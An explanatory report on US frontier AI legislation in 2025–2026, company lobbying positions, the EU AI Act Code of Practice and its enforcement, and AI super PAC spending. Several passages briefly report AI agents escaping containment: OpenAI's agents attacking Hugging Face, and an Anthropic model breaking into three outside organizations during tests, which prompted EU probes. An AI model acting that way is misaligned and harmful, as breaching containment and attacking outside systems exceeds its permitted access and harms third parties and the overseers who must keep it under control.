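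Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the proposed ban on state AI regulation in a New York Times essay on June 5, 2025. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He argued that nobody would be able to act if Congress blocked the states and then did nothing itself. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and manage the risks, and he accepted that such a law could supersede state laws.

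The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strip the moratorium from the package. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Supporters later tried and failed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

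### The executive order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they stayed in force while the administration pressured the states.

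The tech industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic was probably an exception, given what Amodei had written six months earlier. The order also achieved less than its supporters hoped, because the administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework's aims, as listed in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), included protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

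Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said the same day that the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI, but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." CCIA wanted a federal law, but his warning reads like a hint that the industry might sue if Congress wrote a strict one.

### Three proposals in June 2026

OpenAI, a bipartisan pair of House members and Anthropic each published a plan for federal legislation in the first ten days of June.

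OpenAI published its proposal first, on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The company's summary, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposes a national framework based on what the state frontier laws have in common. The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that works with developers on testing, and prepare the rest of the government for AI-related threats.

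A federal version of the state laws would add little burden for OpenAI, because it already had to comply with SB 53. The following month, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the California, New York and Illinois laws as progress toward a national standard. Lehane's plan included an outside evaluator, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that this evaluator could not block a model's release.

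Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on June 4. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would displace laws including California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

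*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. They seem willing to accept audits in exchange for preemption, but that trade was easy for most of their members. The audits would have applied to a handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, while the freeze on state laws would have benefited any software company that develops AI models.

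Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected to the preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) asked for considerably more in its Advanced AI Framework, published on June 10. The framework would cover a developer that trained models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

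These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models, question the company and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. The Massachusetts amendment that Anthropic later praised has nearly the same design.

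The framework suggests ways to limit evaluator shopping. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators could also be paid from a common fund, so that none depends on a single developer for its income.

Anthropic was less demanding about incident reporting. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as under California's SB 53. Theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than SB 53, but loss of control would still count only if it caused death or bodily injury.

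Anthropic also said there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It was less sure how, and listed options. An agency might act when a company skipped a required report or evaluation, when the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company's next releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

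To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go to court before acting, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard has a serious drawback, because if the paperwork was in order, the agency could not act on a danger that its experts saw but the company and its evaluator both missed.

In return, Anthropic would accept narrow preemption. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) quotes its condition that Congress first pass a "rigorous" federal law. Even then, Anthropic wants Congress to displace state law only on the specific functions it takes over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators, and wants courts to resolve ambiguities in the states' favor. Developers that complied with the federal law would still have no immunity from lawsuits, unlike under the liability shield that OpenAI had backed in Illinois. In 2025, Amodei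 had asked mainly for disclosure in exchange for preemption, but a year later the company also wanted outside evaluators and some means of stopping a dangerous model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The sponsors therefore split it up, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

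The bill changed between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. The draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the Act has none. The preemption clause became narrower, so the Act alone would apparently leave California's training-data law in place. But the summary published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no expiry date, so the three-year limit also appears to be gone.

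**Audits and verification.** Besides the yearly compliance audit, the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier. Under the U.S. House text, the verifier must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. The public gets a redacted copy within 30 days.

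The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would not need to hire one until a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the department issued that license on day 180 and the verifier took six months to complete its first report, the report would arrive about two years after enactment.

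The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier committed willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations might become verifiers, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the developer chooses the verifier, and a verifier that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be strict. Most of the pressure to be strict would have to come from the Commerce Department's power to revoke verifiers' licenses.

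**Incident reports.** A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The June draft had allowed 15 days. Members of the public could also send confidential reports to the Commerce Department. An employee could presumably use that channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it.

**Suspension.** The Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before ordering a model's suspension, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Together, a provisional order and a final one could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

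That is a great deal of power for one political appointee, but by then the companies had learned that the government could stop their models without such a law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw one of its models from the public in June. The administration had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

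The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might reasonably prefer a published procedure, with a hearing and a judge, to improvised restrictions.

### OpenAI backs one part

On September 9, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Lehane published a post calling for mandatory national safety requirements. At a roundtable with lawmakers that month, he endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside verification. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, though a spokesperson told CBS News that the company had not endorsed the whole bill.

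Lehane endorsed the more demanding of the bill's two checks, a verifier that judges both whether a company has kept its promises and whether those promises are adequate. The other check, a yearly audit, covers only whether the company has kept them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had opposed outside evaluations in Massachusetts, where the state would have set the rules.

OpenAI's partial endorsement doesn't commit it to the 72-hour deadline, the suspension power or the exact terms of preemption. Its position on blocking releases is the least clear. In June, it proposed an evaluator with no power to stop a release, but in September, as Stanciuc reported, it asked for evaluation "gates" before deployment. A gate might mean that a model must pass an evaluation before release, or only that someone must test it first. If only testing is required, OpenAI could release a model that had done badly, and its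 position would have changed little since June.

### The Senate talks and the White House accord

Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws.

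A federal duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047, which trade associations fought in 2024. How much it would worry companies depends on who could enforce it. Developers might face enormous damages if the victims of a disaster could sue, but the duty might lead only to modest fines if enforcement were left to an agency. Who could enforce it is unclear from the reported terms, and the senators had not published a text.

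Advocacy groups tried to influence the talks. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders for three things:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a floor that states can exceed.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted some form of the second demand. The first was harder to reconcile with Anthropic's plan, which lets each developer write its own safety framework, as the state laws do. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet the first demand by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

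By the end of the month, the negotiations had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, September 29, 2026).

That same day, Trump and six company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to AP, the six were Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it leaves room for regulation later.

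The accord is weak evidence of what the six companies that signed it would accept in a law. Anthropic wants a court to be able to stop dangerous models, and Meta has fought frontier legislation since 2024, but both could sign because neither took on an enforceable duty. At most, the accord shows that none of the six was willing to reject outside auditing in public.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, the press found out that Anthropic had turned its framework into a draft bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarizes the terms.

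Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

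This is narrower than what Anthropic suggested in June, when one of its options was to block a company's next release because the company had skipped an evaluation. Under the October draft, as reported, only an imminent catastrophe would justify blocking a release. The three grounds for blocking do not include automated AI research, which is one of the four dangers in the framework.

Developers could pay their outside evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

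The draft would also displace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and the Massachusetts amendment also covers outside evaluation. If the amendment and Anthropic's federal draft had both passed as written, the draft might have displaced the state provision the company had just endorsed.

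State whistleblower laws would remain in force, and the draft has its own protections, so an employee in California could rely on either the federal provision or SB 53. This could help contractors in particular, because SB 53 doesn't cover them but Anthropic's June framework would.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Soon after the draft leaked, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered its critics in a post. thezvi reproduced the post and objected to nearly every point.

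Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like." He said the draft favors the states where its language is ambiguous and preserves their child protection laws and common law on liability. He promised new wording to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. One reason to include preemption at all, he said, was that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a safety bill without it.

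The blogger replied that this standard was not very strong. He also thought the political bargain was out of date, because Democrats were about to take at least the House and could demand more. His second point has some merit, but Trump had been urging Congress to preempt state laws, and a bill needs his signature unless Congress can override a veto. A bill without any preemption may therefore not become law.

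Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He compared the draft with existing rules on urgent workplace and chemical hazards. The blogger rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, and concluded that the government should take the model down first and argue about it afterward.

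The two procedures might differ less in an obvious emergency than this suggests. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is helping people make a dangerous virus and tells the Commerce Department. The Secretary could issue an order at once under the FRONTIER Act, while department lawyers would first have to persuade a judge under Anthropic's draft. The blogger notes that under the workplace safety rules Cimino mentioned, a court can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic's draft allowed the same, the delay might be a day, but it's unclear from the reported terms whether it does.

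The choice of procedure matters more when the evidence is mixed. If an evaluator thought there was a one-in-five chance of an imminent catastrophe, a cautious Secretary might suspend the model while experts investigated. A judge who had to find that the risk was imminent might well refuse, and the model would keep running. But a Secretary with a grudge against a company could use the same doubt as an excuse to suspend its model. Anthropic's draft therefore protects better than the FRONTIER Act against an unfair official, but less well against a dangerous model. An uncontained catastrophe would be much worse than a few weeks of lost sales, so the critics have the stronger argument, provided that the company gets a prompt hearing.

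Critics also thought the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion was too high. Cimino answered that it came straight from California law. That is true, but California uses the numbers to decide which risks a company must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may stop a model. Commerce would have no power under the bill to halt a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people. Cimino said the threshold would not limit the government's other tools or excuse companies from liability, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the threshold.

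The blogger says the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything at these thresholds. He seems right about blocking but is probably wrong about reporting, because Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, which is roughly what happened in July. Both men consider it an improvement that a court could halt a model the company was using only internally.

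Anthropic's account of the other federal agencies also contains a tension. The draft, as Politico described it, would forbid those agencies to suspend a model, but Cimino said it would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. Export controls removed an Anthropic model from public use in June, so if they remain available, the bill would not prevent a repeat.

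### A federal floor

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that switches to floor preemption. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

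If a federal law sets only a floor, companies lose most of what they hoped to gain from it. Massachusetts, for example, could still require its evaluations every 120 days. CCIA has opposed such rules state by state, with mixed results. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, saying the bill risked "a fragmented regulatory environment," but he signed it.

Supporters of a floor reply that federal law may be weak or become outdated. If Congress set a standard in 2027, barred states from exceeding it, and didn't update it for a decade, states would be stuck with it while the technology changed.

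A federal floor also changes how strict a law a company should want. Under full preemption, a developer that dislikes regulation does best with a weak federal law, because states can't pass anything stricter. If the federal law is only a floor, states are more likely to go further when it is weak. A developer that cares mostly about uniformity would then have a reason to support a strong federal law, because few states would bother to exceed it.

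Anthropic's framework would displace even stricter state laws in the areas that Congress took over, rather than set a minimum that states could exceed, although Congress would first have to enact demanding rules of its own. Cimino's promised changes would exempt more subjects from preemption, but states still could not set stricter rules on the rest.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic caucus would still need four Republican votes, and Trump could veto the bill. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, will be in the new House. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines and whistleblower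 protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Companies that hoped for full preemption are therefore in a weaker position than they were in June. CCIA still wants a single set of national rules, and it is unclear whether it would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and supports outside verification, but it has not said how much state law it would insist on preempting. Anthropic has proposed the most detailed bargain and is now rewriting the part critics disliked most.

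There is less evidence of what the other companies want. Google and Meta signed the accord, and Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, but neither fact shows their position on the FRONTIER Act. Microsoft did not sign the accord. It belongs to BSA, which supported the June draft, but membership is weak evidence of Microsoft's own position.

Andreessen Horowitz has argued since 2024 that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. The June draft would have held the states to that rule for three years. The firm would probably like that part, but the draft's audits would have regulated development at the federal level.

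The table gives each company's latest position for which there is evidence, with dates for older positions. "Unclear" means a company's public statements and reported lobbying don't establish its position.

| Company or group | Audits | Incident reports | Power to block a model | Strength of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports outside verification of whether safeguards are adequate | Backs the Illinois law, which requires them within 72 hours | Unclear; wants evaluation before release | Wants one national standard; how far it should displace state law is unclear |
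| Anthropic | Wants regular reviews by registered evaluators | Yes; its June framework allowed 15 days, and stricter rules are under study | Yes, by a federal judge at the Commerce Department's request | Narrow, and only in return for a strong federal law |
| CCIA | Wants agreed standards first | Unclear | Unclear; warned in March against "overly restrictive" rules | Strong; wants a single national rulebook |
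| Google | Accepted voluntary audits; opposed the Massachusetts evaluations | Unclear | Unclear | Strong in 2025, when its lobbyists reportedly backed the moratorium |
| Meta | Accepted voluntary audits | Unclear | Unclear | Strong in 2025, as for Google |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Strong in 2025, as for Google |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Objected in 2024 that auditors had no agreed standards | Unclear | Opposed SB 1047's shutdown power in 2024 | Strong in 2025, when Marc Andreessen backed the moratorium |

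## Do companies take the same positions in Europe?

Google, Microsoft and Meta have said little about which duties they would accept in an American federal law, but they had to be more specific in Europe. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and in July 2025 the European Commission invited all developers of general-purpose models to sign a code explaining how to comply with it. Most of the big American developers signed the whole code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign.

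### The law and the Code

The AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even one with no office there. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) lists the main duties. Every developer must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk," its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue test.

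These duties are fairly general, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. A company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

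The Code's transparency chapter asks developers to fill in a standard form about each model, mostly for regulators and businesses that build on the model, but doesn't require them to publish the form. A separate chapter covers copyright.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is the closest to California's SB 53. It asks a developer to:

- write a safety framework and follow it;
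- send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a report on a new model's risks before releasing it;
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The EU Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. SB 53 allows 15 days, covers theft only if it results in death or injury, and requires no outside evaluation. But SB 53 makes more information public, because large developers must publish their frameworks, while the Code calls for public summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce the risks.

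### The companies that signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21, plus xAI, but it still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

OpenAI announced on July 11, 2025, the day after the Code appeared, that it would sign. It said it would use the Code to show compliance, and that signing reinforced its existing safety measures. The next month, it asked California to accept compliance with the Code in place of some state duties.

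Anthropic was more supportive, saying that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the required frameworks built on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also asked for flexibility because developers were still working out how to assess some of the risks, the same argument it had made about SB 1047 in 2024.

Google signed the Code while criticizing both it and the law behind it. *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could "chill" AI development in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign because it wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to an excerpt of the interview published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

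xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach." It must still meet the act's documentation and copyright duties, without the legal certainty that signing those chapters would bring. Its partial signature was not a refusal of rules on catastrophic risk, since those are in the chapter it signed.

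### Meta's refusal and the executives' letter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18, 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

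The Code, however, says it helps companies meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones," according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Even so, Meta could reasonably call the Code's outside evaluations an addition, because the act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but doesn't plainly say that outsiders must do it. Meta was free, though, to reject those evaluations and prove compliance by other means.

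The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to reconcile with what Meta said in America. In 2024 it objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that nobody had agreed on standards for the safety tests. A year later it turned down a document that would have given it a standard to follow. Meta may have wanted a different standard, but a lack of standards was evidently not its only objection.

LatestLY also quotes Kaplan as saying that more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses had signed a letter earlier that month asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock." The executives wanted a two-year delay. Catenaa's *Meta Won’t Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) names the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML and the aircraft maker Airbus among the signatories. The Commission did not grant the delay for general-purpose models, and their developers' duties began on August 2, 2025.

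The letter gives Meta only modest support. ASML and Airbus are not known for developing general-purpose models, so they had little reason to sign the Code and probably worried more about other parts of the act. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, is a more useful case because it reportedly signed both the letter and the Code. The two signatures are compatible, since a company can ask for a delay and then, when it doesn't get one, choose the easiest way to comply.

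### Staff who report breaches

The AI Act relies on the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has applied to reports of breaches of the act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If a company fires someone who has made a protected report, it must prove it had another reason.

The Directive also protects some people who go public, which neither SB 53 nor Senator Grassley's federal bill does. A worker is protected if the authorities failed to act on a report in time, or if the worker has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

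Like many American whistleblower laws, the Directive protects reports of legal breaches but not reports of dangers that break no law. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reports that the company is ignoring a serious danger from one of its most advanced models will often be reporting a breach too.

The Directive's weak point is its geographic reach. Each member state implements it through its own law and courts, but many safety researchers at frontier developers work in San Francisco or London. They could report to the AI Office in Brussels, which has opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a researcher fired in California for doing so would probably have to rely on American law.

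The Code might help such a researcher a little, because it isn't limited to staff in Europe. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to promote a healthy "risk culture," for example by telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But this is a promise to a regulator, and it doesn't clearly give a fired employee a right to sue.

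Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not mention whistleblowers when they announced that they would sign, and Meta and xAI objected to other things. As with SB 1047, their silence doesn't show whether they accepted the protections.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

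Two days before these powers took effect, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorsed the Code again and asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based." Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a single Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit both California's SB 53 and the Code. This somewhat weakens the patchwork argument, since one document can apparently cover much of what California and the EU ask for.

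The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

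In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The demands to the two American companies followed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure in the summer that its model had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

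The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

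On the official's reading, the law would apply to a test only if the company's precautions failed, which is awkward because the company has to take those precautions before the test. Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption might also be irrelevant if a model was already on sale when the company tested it.

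It is unclear whether either company will rely on the exemption. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally, so if Anthropic relied on the exemption, it would be arguing for a gap in European law that it wants Congress to avoid. OpenAI would have a similar problem because it asked Congress in September to require evaluations before deployment.

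### Principle, legal duty or fear of fines?

The table sets each company's response to the Code beside its American record.

| Company | Code of Practice | American positions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed and praised it | Endorsed SB 53 before the vote; backs outside evaluation in Massachusetts and in federal law |
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed SB 1047; never formally opposed SB 53; opposed the Massachusetts evaluations; wants mandatory national rules |
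| Google | Signed, with criticism | Opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations; reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium |
| Microsoft | Signed | Opposed SB 1047; reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |
| Amazon | Signed | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Musk endorsed SB 1047; xAI took no public position on SB 53 |
| Meta | Refused | Opposed SB 1047; reportedly lobbied for the moratorium; praised SB 53 after it became law |

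Amazon, Google and Microsoft look the least consistent. All three signed a European code with stricter terms than SB 53 within about two months of the reports that they were lobbying for the moratorium.

The most likely explanation is that the AI Act was already law. In the United States these companies could still hope to prevent state rules, but in Europe they could only choose how to comply. Google's statement fits this explanation well, since the company criticized the act while agreeing to follow the Code. Signing the Code is therefore weak evidence that a company would support similar duties where it still had a chance of defeating them.

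Fear of fines probably influenced companies' decisions to sign the Code. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories were likely to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But Meta faced the same maximum fine and still refused, so the threat can't have been overwhelming. Meta may have judged that the Code would burden it more than it would other companies, or that it could defend its own method of compliance.

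Principle explains more of Anthropic's behavior. The company backed SB 53 when it could have stayed silent, and it has since asked for stronger duties in the United States. But supporting such rules is also in its interest, because rules based on a company's existing policy take less work for that company to follow than for a rival that has to write a policy from scratch.

OpenAI and Google both opposed the Massachusetts evaluations after signing a code that asks for outside evaluators. Having signed it, they can't easily object to outside evaluation in principle. But the Code lets a developer skip it for some models, doesn't impose the 120-day schedule in the Massachusetts amendment, and comes from a single regulator for 27 countries. OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts proposal largely because of the frequency of the reviews and the risk of different rules in each state, so its two positions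 are more consistent than they first appear.

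## How do founders and investors spend money on these bills?

Since August 2025, AI founders and investors have spent heavily on trying to influence which lawmakers get to vote on AI bills. Two rival networks put more than $110 million into the 2026 midterm elections, according to totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One of them spent about $8 million trying to keep the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act out of Congress.

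### Why use a super PAC?

A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, and spend the money on ads for or against candidates. It can't give money to candidates or plan its ads with them. An ordinary company PAC can give to candidates, but it raises much less. Anthropic formed a company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, and it takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

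Both AI networks also include a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Elections can't be its main activity, which usually means it must spend less than half of its money on them, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. If the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, so the public doesn't learn who originally gave the money.

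A founder who dislikes a bill can fund a super PAC, which can help or threaten a legislator without taking a position on any bill. A public letter would have to give reasons, which the bill's author could answer, and the next amendment might make it out of date.

AI super PACs can also campaign on subjects more popular than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One group funded both an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and an ad calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." A rival network also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of these ads mentioned AI.

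This approach to political spending comes from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Brown lost, and other politicians could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry. If a threat like this works, the industry rarely has to carry it out, and much of the effect is that some bills are never introduced.

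### Leading the Future

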